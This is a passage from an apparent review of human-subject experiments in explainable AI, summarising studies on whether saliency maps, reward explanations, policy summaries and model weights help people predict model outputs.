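People also have expectations about a model before they see any explanation. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed people photographs and asked which of two labels the image classifier ResNet-50 had given each one. Participants who saw no explanation mostly chose the label they thought was true, a habit the researchers call *belief projection*. They correctly predicted the network's label for 85.3% of the images it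 had classified correctly, but only 32.5% of those it had got wrong. Because the experiment included twice as many errors as correct classifications, their overall score was 49.8%, close to chance.

They then tried to correct it with *Bayesian teaching*. Whereas the teaching dimension concerns whole models, Bayesian teaching chooses examples for their probable effect on a learner's next answer:

P(teacher shows examples E) ∝ P(learner predicts y* for image x after seeing E)

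Here y* is the label the network gave. If a learner would predict this label with a probability of 90% after seeing one set of examples and 30% after seeing another, the teacher shows the first set three times as often. The same calculation can be used to choose pixels instead of whole images, producing a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of the picture that lead to the network's answer.

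Participants who saw two helpful examples of each label, along with saliency maps, scored 55.0% overall. They were right about 44.0% of the network's errors and 78.9% of its correct answers. Some of the improvement could have come from expecting more errors in general, which would have raised anybody's score in this experiment. But accuracy rose by 11 points on the errors and fell by only 6 on the correct answers, so people probably also learned something about particular images from the explanations.

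The "learner" in the teaching formula was a modified copy of ResNet-50 and not a theory of how people think. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, note that its predictions correlated only weakly with people's answers, and they replaced it with a theory based on Shepard's law. They assume that a person who sees a saliency map e for an image x judges the probability of each label c by Bayes' rule:

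P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x)·P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x)·P(c′ | x)

The sum covers all the labels on offer. P(c | x) is what the person would have guessed without a map, which brings in belief projection. The other term, p(e | c, x), depends on how closely the map resembles the one that the person would have drawn to justify label c:

p(e | c, x) = λ·exp(−λ·(1 − sim))

The similarity, sim, is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap, and λ controls how much the difference matters.

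Suppose a photograph shows a barn with a weathervane, and someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the network labelled it "barn" and a 20% chance that it labelled it "flagpole". The saliency map mostly highlights the weathervane. The map's similarity to what this person would have marked is 0.3 for a barn and 0.8 for a flagpole. With λ = 3, the formula lowers the probability of "barn" from 80% to 47%, so the person should now think "flagpole" is slightly more likely.

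To test the theory, the researchers used 89 images, 59 of which the network had misclassified. They asked 137 people to mark the regions that would justify one label or the other. Another 41 people guessed the network's answers without saliency maps and chose the true label 73% of the time. A further 46 people guessed with maps. Across the images, the theory's predictions correlated strongly with how often the group with maps guessed right (ρ = 0.86).

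That figure overstates how well the theory does, because its starting probabilities came from people who had answered the same questions without maps. It is more informative to compare the theory with a version that used only these starting probabilities, which fitted the answers significantly worse. Versions that measured similarity pixel by pixel, or didn't let its effect fade steadily with distance, also fitted significantly worse. The maps made people worse at predicting the network on 33 of the 89 images, and the theory accounted for these cases too.

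The theory combines parts of both accounts, since people infer something hidden (the network's label) by judging similarity. But its formula treats each image separately, so somebody could follow it perfectly and learn nothing general about the network. The theory can therefore explain how people read a saliency map, but not what they know about the network after seeing 89 of them.

### Inferring an agent's goal or copying its actions

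A more direct comparison of inferring and matching comes from research on *agents*, programs that take a series of actions, for example to steer a robot or play a game. An agent's *policy* gives the action it takes in each situation, so the policy is its input-output function. Its *reward function* scores situations, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is often a weighted sum of features, like the loan score:

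R(s) = ω·Φ(s)

where Φ(s) lists the features of situation s and ω their weights. These weights are usually not the numbers inside the agent's own network. But they resemble the bank's 3, −2 and −1 in that a person who knows them can work out what the agent will do, provided the person also knows how the world responds to each action.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied what people learn from a summary of an agent's behaviour, which shows a small set of situations and the action the agent took in each. They considered two ways people might generalise. With *inverse reinforcement learning*, a learner infers the rewards that would make the observed actions sensible, then uses them to plan what to do in new situations. With *imitation learning*, a learner copies what the agent did in similar situations, without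 needing to infer its rewards.

In inverse reinforcement learning, each observed action rules out some possible weights. If the agent chose action a over a′, then

ω·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) adds up the features that the agent can expect to meet after taking action a, with later ones counting for less. For example, if an agent could reach a blue tile by going left or a red tile by going right, and nothing else differed, going left shows that blue is worth at least as much as red. A good summary for this learner contains the actions that rule out the most. The imitation learner gives each unseen situation an average of the actions in neighbouring ones, weighted by similarity, so it needs examples close to the situations it will meet.

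Lage and colleagues prepared summaries for both types of learner in two settings. In the gridworld, an agent moves across coloured tiles, and each colour has its own reward. In the HIV simulator, an agent uses six blood measurements to decide whether to give a patient one, both or neither of two drugs. Simulated learners did well only with the type of summary designed for them. The table shows the share of nine test questions that these learners answered correctly.

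| Setting and summary | Learner that matches cases | Learner that infers rewards |
|---|---|---|
| HIV, summary for matching | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| HIV, summary for inferring | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Gridworld, summary for matching | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Gridworld, summary for inferring | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Then 147 people took the same test. Each saw one summary from one of the two settings, predicted the agent's action in the nine new situations, and described how they had decided. One researcher sorted the descriptions by strategy and another checked the result. The researchers had disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the blood measurements so that participants couldn't rely on medical knowledge.

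In the HIV task, 78% of participants described matching cases. One wrote that they chose by "the similarity of the blood tests levels" in the examples. Only one participant described inferring what the treatment was for. Participants were right 45% of the time with the summary designed for matching and 33% of the time with the one designed for inferring, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference between the summaries, about one question in nine, is statistically significant and in the direction the simulations predicted.

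In the gridworld, by contrast, 27% of people described working out the agent's goal, such as reaching a blue square, and 15% described matching cases. Accuracy was nearly the same for the two types of summary (38% and 37%), but people who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described matching cases.

The simulated learners suggest that inferring goals can work better than matching cases in the gridworld, but the participants' answers aren't enough to show that it does. Only 31 gridworld participants gave answers that fitted either strategy, and the other descriptions, more than half, were too vague to classify. All the descriptions were self-reports from after the test, and people don't always know how they made a decision. Someone who had noticed that the agent always headed for blue would also have found it easy to describe a strategy and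 to do well on the test. Lage and colleagues didn't assign people to strategies, so careful participants may have been more likely to find the goal.

People also judged similarity differently from the computer. Some compared the overall shape of the bar charts of blood measurements, while others compared the height of each bar. In the gridworld, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that it responded only to colours. A summary that is ideal for a simulated learner may therefore be far from ideal for a person who uses the same strategy with different features.

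Lage and colleagues suggest that people fall back on matching in unfamiliar settings. A related explanation is that knowing a goal is useful only to someone who can work out how to reach it. Anyone can see which moves lead to a blue square, but someone who knew exactly which blood values the HIV agent preferred still could not choose a treatment without knowing what the drugs do.

Newer methods often assume that people generalise by inference. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (2025), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, choose demonstrations for a learner who holds several guesses about the reward function and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. The method gives higher values to actions that are likely under the true rewards but unlikely under the learner's current guesses. An action with a probability of 90% under the true rewards and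 30% on average under the guesses gets a value of 3, while one that the learner already expects gets about 1. The researchers have not yet tested the method on people, and the HIV results suggest that it would suit some tasks much better than others.

### Showing an agent's rewards or its actions

An explanation can state the rewards instead of leaving people to infer them. One reason to do so is that goals can be much simpler than the behaviour they produce. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) repeat an example in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but knows where the journey will end. Michaud and colleagues expect agents' methods to become complicated faster than their goals as the agents become more capable.

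They also found that different rewards can produce the same behaviour, much as different parameters can give the same loan decisions. In a small gridworld, the true reward function gave one point for reaching a goal tile. A network learned from examples a function that instead gave a point whenever no goal tile was visible, which was equivalent because the agent covered the tile when it reached it. With two goal tiles, the two functions gave very different outputs, yet agents trained on them still performed almost equally well. But if the world contained an object that removed all the goal tiles, an agent trained on the learned function would go straight to it. Someone could predict this from the learned rewards but not from watching the agent alone.

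In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah sorted explanations into two categories. Explanations in feature space describe the features and their weights, and explanations in policy space show what the agent does. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), they compared explanations and found that stating the reward directly worked well whether the reward function had few features or many. The next best were *abstractions*, which group related features. As the number of features grew, people understood less and found the task more demanding. Explanations that gave all or nearly all of the reward information also increased people's workload, while abstractions reduced it in the complex settings.

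Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared showing rewards with showing actions in more detail in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They showed rewards with *reward decomposition*, which trains an agent to predict each type of future reward separately and choose the action with the highest total. Suppose a driving agent predicts six points for speed and one for changing lanes if it accelerates, but two for speed and four for changing lanes if it moves left. It accelerates because seven is more than six, and a bar chart shows that speed was the main reason. They showed actions with *HIGHLIGHTS*, which picks situations where the choice of action makes a big difference to the expected reward.

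Participants saw either these important situations or a random sample of situations, with or without reward bars, and said which of two types of reward the agent gave more weight to. After the researchers screened out careless answers, there were 127 people who judged agents driving on a highway and 159 who judged agents playing the video game Pacman.

Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both settings. Choosing important situations helped in Pacman when there were no bars, but made no significant difference on the highway. Adding important situations to the bars didn't help overall, though it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. Examples are a driver that got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and a Pacman that valued eating ghosts only slightly more than eating ordinary pills. The table shows how often people judged these two agents correctly.

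| What people saw | Fast driver | Ghost-eating Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Random situations | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Important situations | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Random situations and reward bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Important situations and reward bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap considerably, so the table is only weak evidence that actions can add something to rewards. The main result favours reward bars, but the test also favoured them because participants had to rank the agent's priorities, which is almost exactly what the bars show. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given the bars an advantage. They didn't ask participants to predict what the agents would do next.

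*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports an earlier experiment with 124 people and a strategy game. Researchers scored participants' descriptions of how the agent worked. Only participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw no explanations.

The Pacman agents also show why reward bars can be more useful than raw weights. The game gives one point for an ordinary pill, five for a power pill and at least twenty for a ghost. An agent trained on these unadjusted rewards still concentrated on ordinary pills, because the maze contains so many. Someone who saw only the weights would probably have expected it to hunt ghosts. The bars prevent this mistake because they show the total reward the agent expects from each source, which reflects the maze's layout.

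### From knowing the rewards to predicting the actions

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measured knowledge of rewards and knowledge of behaviour separately. To test the former, they asked people to rank features by their reward, and then compared all the pairs in the ranking with the true ones:

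score = pairs in both rankings / pairs in either ranking

If an agent values speed over lane changes and lane changes over the right-hand lane, the true ranking contains three pairs. A person who swaps the last two gets two pairs right and one wrong. The two rankings then share two of four distinct pairs, which gives a score of 0.5. To test knowledge of behaviour, the researchers asked people to draw the best path through a grid and scored each path from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best).

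The explanations were coloured maps that grouped squares with similar rewards, and the researchers varied two properties of these groups. *Complexity* is the amount of information the groups contain, which is one bit for two equally large groups and two bits for four. *Distortion* is the average squared error when someone estimates each square's reward by its group's average. For example, if four squares have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.6 and −1, grouping the two high ones and the two low ones gives averages of 0.9 and −0.8 and a distortion of 0.025. More groups usually mean less distortion, so to separate the effects of the two properties, the researchers also made maps with groups that had little to do with the rewards, such as vertical strips.

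In one version of the task, 51 people saw grids in which each square had its own reward. People ranked the rewards much better when distortion was low, and the correlation between distortion and ranking accuracy was −0.83 for one type of grid and −0.97 for the other. Distortion was less strongly correlated with how well people drew paths, at −0.68 and −0.63. People also found complex maps more demanding, though when the researchers analysed the two types of grid separately, this was statistically clear for only one.

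In another version, 47 people saw a map showing the rewards of different colours, then had to find a path through a separate grid of coloured samples. Lower distortion still helped them rank the colours, but had no significant effect on their paths. Sanneman and colleagues point out that participants had to transfer what they had learned from the map to the grid, and that some could find the best path by luck. Their results suggest people can know an agent's rewards fairly well and still struggle to work out what the agent should do.

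So the better format depends on what people need to know and whether they can plan. Stating the rewards works best for questions about an agent's priorities and should also help with unusual situations, as long as people can see where each action leads. If there are many features, grouping them is usually worth the lost detail. Examples of actions are a better choice when planning is too difficult, as in the HIV task, and when new situations will resemble the examples.

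In an experiment on teaching a robot, seeing its behaviour was not enough for people to identify what it had failed to learn properly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had 12 people guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. The robot was supposed to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and from people, but it had not properly learned one of these features in training. Before participants gave new demonstrations, the robot either named the feature it was uncertain about, showed the path it currently rated best, or gave no information.

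When the robot named the feature, nearly all participants said they had concentrated on it. After watching the robot's path, they often concentrated on the wrong one. The robot's learned rewards improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it had named the feature, but became slightly worse in the other two conditions. However, the learning program gave extra weight to the named feature in the new demonstrations, and it had no comparable information in the other conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three, the differences were no longer significant. The advantage therefore came largely from the program having information about what people had paid attention to, and there is only weak evidence that people gave better demonstrations when the robot named the feature.

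Of the twelve participants, five preferred hearing the name of the feature, because it told them where to direct their efforts. Another five preferred seeing the robot's path, and some of them said that correcting a concrete movement was easier than starting from scratch. The remaining two preferred to get no information.

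## Experiments with simple models: showing the weights or letting people test inputs

With a small model, experimenters can show one group of people the weights and let another group try out inputs without seeing the weights. If both groups then answer the same questions about the model, the experimenters can compare their scores to see which kind of access helped more.

### A breakdown of the score or adjustable inputs

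The closest experiment to this comparison is about university admissions. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a linear model on 100 invented applicants to a master's programme, each with fifteen attributes such as test scores and grades. The model adds up the weighted attributes and turns the total into one of four decisions: strong reject, weak reject, weak accept or strong accept.

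The researchers analysed the answers of 199 people they had recruited online, about 70% of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms. They assigned each person at random to one of five web pages. Two pages had a bar chart that showed how much each attribute added to an applicant's total and where the boundaries between the four decisions were. Two other pages showed only the attributes and the decision. In each pair, one page let people change the attributes and see how the decision changed, while the other only let them scroll through a fixed set of applicants. The fifth page, for the control group, just listed the attributes the model uses.

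For the loan applicant at (2, 2.2), such a bar chart would show 6 points for income, −4.4 for debt and −1 for the constant, and a person could work out the weights from these numbers. An adjustable page without the chart would show only "approve", and a person could raise the debt until the answer changed at 2.5. So the chart gives information about the parameters, while the adjustable page gives information about the function. The chart also reveals the total score, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the two kinds of information.

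Participants answered twelve questions. Three asked whether raising an attribute would improve an applicant's chances, worsen them or make no difference. The researchers hid these attributes' names because anybody would guess that better grades help. Four questions asked which of several changes would help an applicant most, for example 15 more points on the verbal or the quantitative part of an entrance exam. The other five asked people to predict a decision or to pick which of three applicants had the best chance.

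| Web page | Correct answers out of 12 | Extra minutes compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes (control) | 4.6 | – |
| Fixed applicants, decisions only | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Fixed applicants, with bar chart | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Adjustable applicants, decisions only | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Adjustable applicants, with bar chart | 7.5 | 7.1 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all four explanation pages beat the control page, but their results table shows that the gain of 0.55 questions from the page with fixed applicants and no chart is not statistically significant. People on that page saw 20 applicants, five for each decision, which is much like reading a list of past loan decisions. Those 20 examples seem to have taught them little or nothing about a model with fifteen attributes.

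The researchers estimated that adjustable inputs added 2.06 correct answers and the bar chart added 1.09, with no significant interaction. Both figures are probably a little too high, because they match the group averages only if the baseline combines the control group with the people who saw fixed applicants and no chart. Comparing just the four explanation pages gives about 1.6 extra answers for adjustable inputs and 0.7 for the chart. Adjustable inputs still helped more, but 0.7 is close to the smallest effect an experiment of this size can detect.

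People with adjustable inputs also spent 4.75 minutes longer by the researchers' estimate, so some of their advantage may come from longer study. Cheng and colleagues describe people using the pages to answer the quiz, so someone with adjustable inputs could have entered the applicant from a question and read off the decision. Being able to do this would be a good reason to give people such a tool, but correct answers obtained this way wouldn't mean that people had learned the function.

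The researchers report only total scores, so we can't tell whether the chart helped more with questions about the direction of an attribute's effect, or whether adjustable inputs helped more with predictions.

Testing inputs also has a weakness when the model gives only a few possible answers, because many changes have no visible effect. In a workshop before the experiment, one person couldn't tell whether an early version of the page had registered a change. In the loan model, raising the income of the applicant at (2, 2.2) to 3 leaves the answer at "approve", although the score rises from 0.6 to 3.6. A bar chart would show that rise, but people with both the chart and adjustable inputs answered only about 0.6 more questions correctly than people with adjustable inputs alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

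The bar chart also did not clearly increase how well people felt they understood the model, while adjustable inputs raised this by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart may have made people aware of how complicated the model was.

### Working through the arithmetic

In principle, somebody who has all of a model's parameters can predict every output. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can do this in practice. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930 who had passed a check on simple addition and said they had tried their best.

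Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The data were artificial and the inputs were labelled with letters, so people couldn't rely on knowledge of a subject. They saw the tree as a flow chart. For the other two models, they got a worksheet with every weight and instructions on what to multiply and add. On one worksheet, they had to multiply −218 by 0.2 and −220 by −0.09, add three more products and a constant, and turn the total into a probability with a formula they could paste into a search engine.

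After participants answered yes or no, the researchers changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet for new ones. Guessing would get 50% correct on either question.

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
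| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 64% for logistic regression is low, given that people had every weight and step-by-step instructions. If everyone had either calculated correctly or guessed at random, only about 27% would have calculated correctly, compared with about 54% for the tree. This estimate is rough because people can make an arithmetic mistake and still get a result on the right side of the threshold.

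When an input to a linear model changes, people can take a shortcut by multiplying the change by the input's weight and adding the result to the old total. They spent much less time on the question about the changed input than on the original one, so they probably didn't repeat the whole calculation. In a neural network, the change has to pass through several units, and people did no better than guessing.

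Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to reach each answer. They report that accuracy falls as this number grows, but the pattern is clear only for decision trees. People took longer as the number of operations grew, for both the original and the changed input, and some needed more than half an hour for a neural network. The networks always required more operations than the logistic regressions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the calculation's length from that of the model type. Length probably matters for linear models too. Arora and colleagues report that people in an experiment from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

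These participants didn't have to remember anything, so somebody who had memorised the weights perfectly would have had no advantage over them. Difficulty with calculation therefore limits how much knowing all the parameters can help people predict.

### Equations, plots and what people read into them

A plot of the function can spare people the arithmetic. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people explanations of either a logistic regression or a decision tree. The models rated a patient's risk of a disease as high or low, using up to seven facts such as age, blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). About four in five participants said they had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

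Every participant saw four explanations. One was the model itself, shown either as an equation with a table of coefficients or as a tree. Another was a plot of the model's output for one patient as two features varied and the rest stayed fixed. The other two were a bar chart of each feature's overall importance and a counterfactual. To stop people from combining the explanations, the researchers used a different patient and a different disease for each one.

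For each explanation, participants judged one statement that they could check against it and one that they couldn't. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Correct about the checkable statement |
|---|---|
| Plot of the model's answers | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| Equation or tree | 50% |

The large gap in how well people seemed to understand a plot of the function and its parameters may reflect the questions as much as the explanations, because people judged different statements for each explanation. With the plot, for example, they might judge whether raising a patient's glucose to 135 would change the prediction, which they could check by finding a point on the chart. Judging an equation takes more steps, although the researchers tried to make the statements equally difficult.

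People were much worse at recognising what they could not infer from an explanation. They correctly answered "cannot infer" 39% of the time for counterfactuals and less often for the other three, compared with 33% for random guessing. Several of these mistakes involved inferring one description of the model from the other. For instance, one statement was that the two features in the plot were the most influential of all seven. The plot shows how the answer depends on those two features for one patient, and the researchers had picked the two at random from the features the model used.

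Another statement claimed, based on the importance chart, that raising BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. For the logistic regression, the chart showed the size of each coefficient but not its sign. A similar chart for the bank would show income at 60% and debt at 40%, and a reader could only guess that debt counts against the applicant. People who accepted unsupported statements like this about the importance chart, equation or tree were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

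Plots can also describe models more flexible than a weighted sum. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a study of models that add up a contribution from each feature, which can depend on the values of other features. After instructions on reading plots of these contributions, 25 people, from novices to experts, answered five warm-up questions about an artificial model with 83.2% accuracy. This result is encouraging, but the group was small and these were the practice questions.

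### Guessing a text classifier's answer and changing it

Xuan's and Slack's participants could look at the explanation while they answered. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested what people could do after the explanation was taken away. The researchers recruited 173 people to study models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time when they try to spot fake reviews, so the researchers expected participants to have few preconceptions that could be mistaken for knowledge of the model.

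One program was a logistic regression with a weight for each word, and it classified 87.8% of reviews correctly. The other was based on BERT, a large neural network for text, and classified 89.8% correctly.

Each participant worked on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. They first guessed the program's answer. After seeing whether they were right, they had three minutes to edit the review so that the program became less confident in its answer or, ideally, changed it. They weren't supposed to alter what the review said about the stay, so they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but not add a complaint about the staff. The program's answer and confidence updated as they typed.

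During training, most groups also saw highlights that showed how much each word counted. The control groups never saw highlights, and nobody saw them during the test. Everyone could test inputs, so the experiment measured what seeing the weights added. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, which means they saw the program's answers to about 225 different texts.

These are the results for the logistic regression. The drops in confidence are in percentage points.

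| | No explanation | Weights highlighted in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Answers changed by editing, training | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| Answers changed by editing, test | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Drop in confidence, training | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| Drop in confidence, test | 5.9 | 8.9 |

Both groups guessed barely better than a coin toss. The weights helped people a great deal with editing while they could see them, but most of this advantage disappeared in the test, leaving an extra drop in confidence of about three points. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5% level, but their table marks it as significant only at the weaker 10% level.

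The researchers tried two kinds of explanation for BERT. The first kind, which included LIME and integrated gradients, scores the words of one review at a time. The second used a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates a complex one. The researchers trained a linear model to reproduce BERT's answers to 13,700 more hotel reviews, and it matched BERT on 88.2% of them. One group saw highlights based on the surrogate's weights. Another group saw these highlights and a list of the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake".

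| Explanation of BERT in training | Correct guesses | Answers changed, test | Drop in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Surrogate's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Surrogate's weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

Again, no explanation clearly improved people's guesses. In the editing test, only the group with the word list did clearly better than the control group, although there was weaker evidence that the surrogate's weights alone also helped. Around one in five edits involved a word from the list, even in the test, when people no longer had the list, so they must have remembered quite a few of the words or what they had in common.

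The researchers calculated the surrogate's weights from BERT's answers alone, not from its parameters, and would have got the same weights for any other network with the same answers. The most useful explanation in this experiment therefore described BERT's input-output function, although it took the form of a short list of weights.

LIME's scores are weights too, and people did pay attention to them. The first word they replaced in a review was among the top fifth of highlighted words in 67% of cases. But these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the surrogate. LIME also calculates new scores for every review, so people have no single list to learn. Either problem could explain why LIME didn't help, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

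### Why a few known weights help more with editing than with guessing

Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn how some words affect the model's answer without understanding how all the words combine to produce it.

Suppose a review has 100 different words, and each adds some positive or negative amount to a score for "fake". The amounts are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. The program answers "fake" if the total is above zero. Somebody knows exactly what k of the words contribute and knows nothing about the rest. The best this person can do is to add up the known amounts and go by the sign, which gives the right answer with probability

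1/2 + arcsin(√(k/100))/π

| Words known | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 90 | 90% |

So a person who knew the exact weights of ten words would still be wrong about 40% of the time, and one who knew only whether each weight was positive or negative would do slightly worse. In real reviews a few words have unusually large weights, so knowing the right ten would help more, but the participants had to discover or remember those words first.

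Lowering the program's confidence requires much less knowledge. A person only needs to know whether a word raises or lowers the score for "fake", because deleting a word that raises it lowers the score by the same amount, whatever the other 99 words contribute. Changing the answer is harder because the edits must outweigh the whole total, which depends on the sizes of the weights. This would fit the results for the logistic regression, where people who had seen the weights lowered the program's confidence slightly more in the test but changed hardly any more answers.

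The same thing happens with two features. A loan officer who knows only that debt counts against applicants can correctly advise the rejected applicant at (2, 2.6) to owe less. But the officer can't work out that the bank would reject this person, or that a debt just under 2.5 would get them approved.

This may also be why showing the breakdown raised scores in the admissions experiment, while showing word weights didn't improve guesses about reviews. Seven of Cheng and colleagues' twelve questions were about the effect of changing an attribute, so people could answer them by knowing the direction of an effect or comparing two effects. All of Arora and colleagues' guessing questions required people to weigh up a whole review.

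### Weights that fit or contradict common sense

Most of these experimenters tried to prevent people's knowledge of the subject from affecting the results. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some attributes, and Slack and colleagues used letters instead of names. In *Rules or Weights?*, people predicted whether a model would call a mushroom "Type 1" or "Type 2", without being told that one of these meant poisonous. This makes the test cleaner, but people outside an experiment usually know what the features mean.

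Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one. They asked 782 people whether defendants would commit another crime within two years, and 561 people whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject. Each person made 32 predictions, first alone and then after seeing the model's prediction, and later answered questions about the model.

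Depending on their group, participants saw the overall importance of each feature, each feature's contribution to the prediction, similar cases, a counterfactual or no explanation. The researchers wanted to know whether an explanation helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree.

*Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that many of the explanations achieved none of these aims in the task about forests. In the task about defendants, feature contributions achieved more of them than the other explanations did. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, which covers three experiments and two levels of model complexity, reports that feature contributions kept this advantage on familiar subjects even when the model was complex.

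General knowledge can't be the whole reason, because the people who saw no explanation had it too. Perhaps a contribution is easier to remember and apply when it fits what a person already believes. If a model adds to a defendant's risk score for earlier convictions, most people will expect it to do the same for the next defendant. They have no such expectations about how, say, a hillside's slope affects the type of tree.

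Familiarity with a subject can also make a model harder to understand. In interviews for *Comparables XAI* (2026), people used explanations to estimate house prices, salaries or energy consumption. Some of the less technical participants struggled to make sense of the factors from a linear regression. One person objected to the weight the model gave to education when estimating salaries, arguing that nobody would care about a degree after 25 years of work. That may be a good point about salaries, but anyone who wants to predict the model's output still has to use that weight.

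Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied weights whose sign seems wrong. They trained logistic regressions to classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. In reviews of car products, the word "fit" counted towards a negative review. This weight was correct, because customers tend to mention fit only when a part doesn't fit.

The researchers then gave 300 people tools for making sense of such words. One was a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word. People who had only this chart correctly judged whether the word counted as positive or negative, but they didn't find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Combining the chart with example reviews or typical phrases gave the best results. For the word "minutes", the phrases included "5 minutes to install" from positive reviews and "broke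 within minutes" from negative ones. Such phrases helped people explain why a word counted as it did.

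## Experiments with neural networks and language models: predicting outputs from explanations

Slack and colleagues could give people every weight of a model because their models were small. Researchers can't do this with large networks, so they can't compare knowledge of the parameters with knowledge of the function. Instead, they give people a more readable explanation and test what people then know about the function.

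### Film reviews, incomes and photographs

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the answers for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the network's answers to altered inputs, first without explanations of the originals and then with them. The network was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't do well just by giving the true answer.

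The explanations were LIME scores, anchor rules, a series of edits leading to a different answer, a similar known case, or all four together. The table shows how much each one changed accuracy, in percentage points. The first two result columns split the students' answers by subject, and the last two split the same answers by type of test.

| | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
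|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor rules | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Similar case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes are statistically significant: LIME for incomes, and similar cases in the counterfactual test. Chance would produce about one significant result in twenty, so this is weak evidence that any explanations worked. The experiment was also too small to rule out moderate benefits, since most figures are uncertain by about ten points either way.

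One film review shows how an explanation can be accurate but useless for the next prediction. The network rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor rule was only that the word "bittersweet" was enough for this rating. The altered review called the film "teary" instead, and the network rated it negative. The rule doesn't apply to a review without "bittersweet", so it didn't help students. After seeing the various explanations, they got only 7 of 13 predictions about this review right.

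In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of image classifiers on 1,150 people. Participants studied photographs with the network's answers, and most saw maps of the pixels that mattered to those answers. They then predicted the network's answers for new photographs without maps. A control group studied maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of a photograph and did not depend on the network. The table gives the average accuracy over three rounds of training and testing.

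| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Varied photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated to the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
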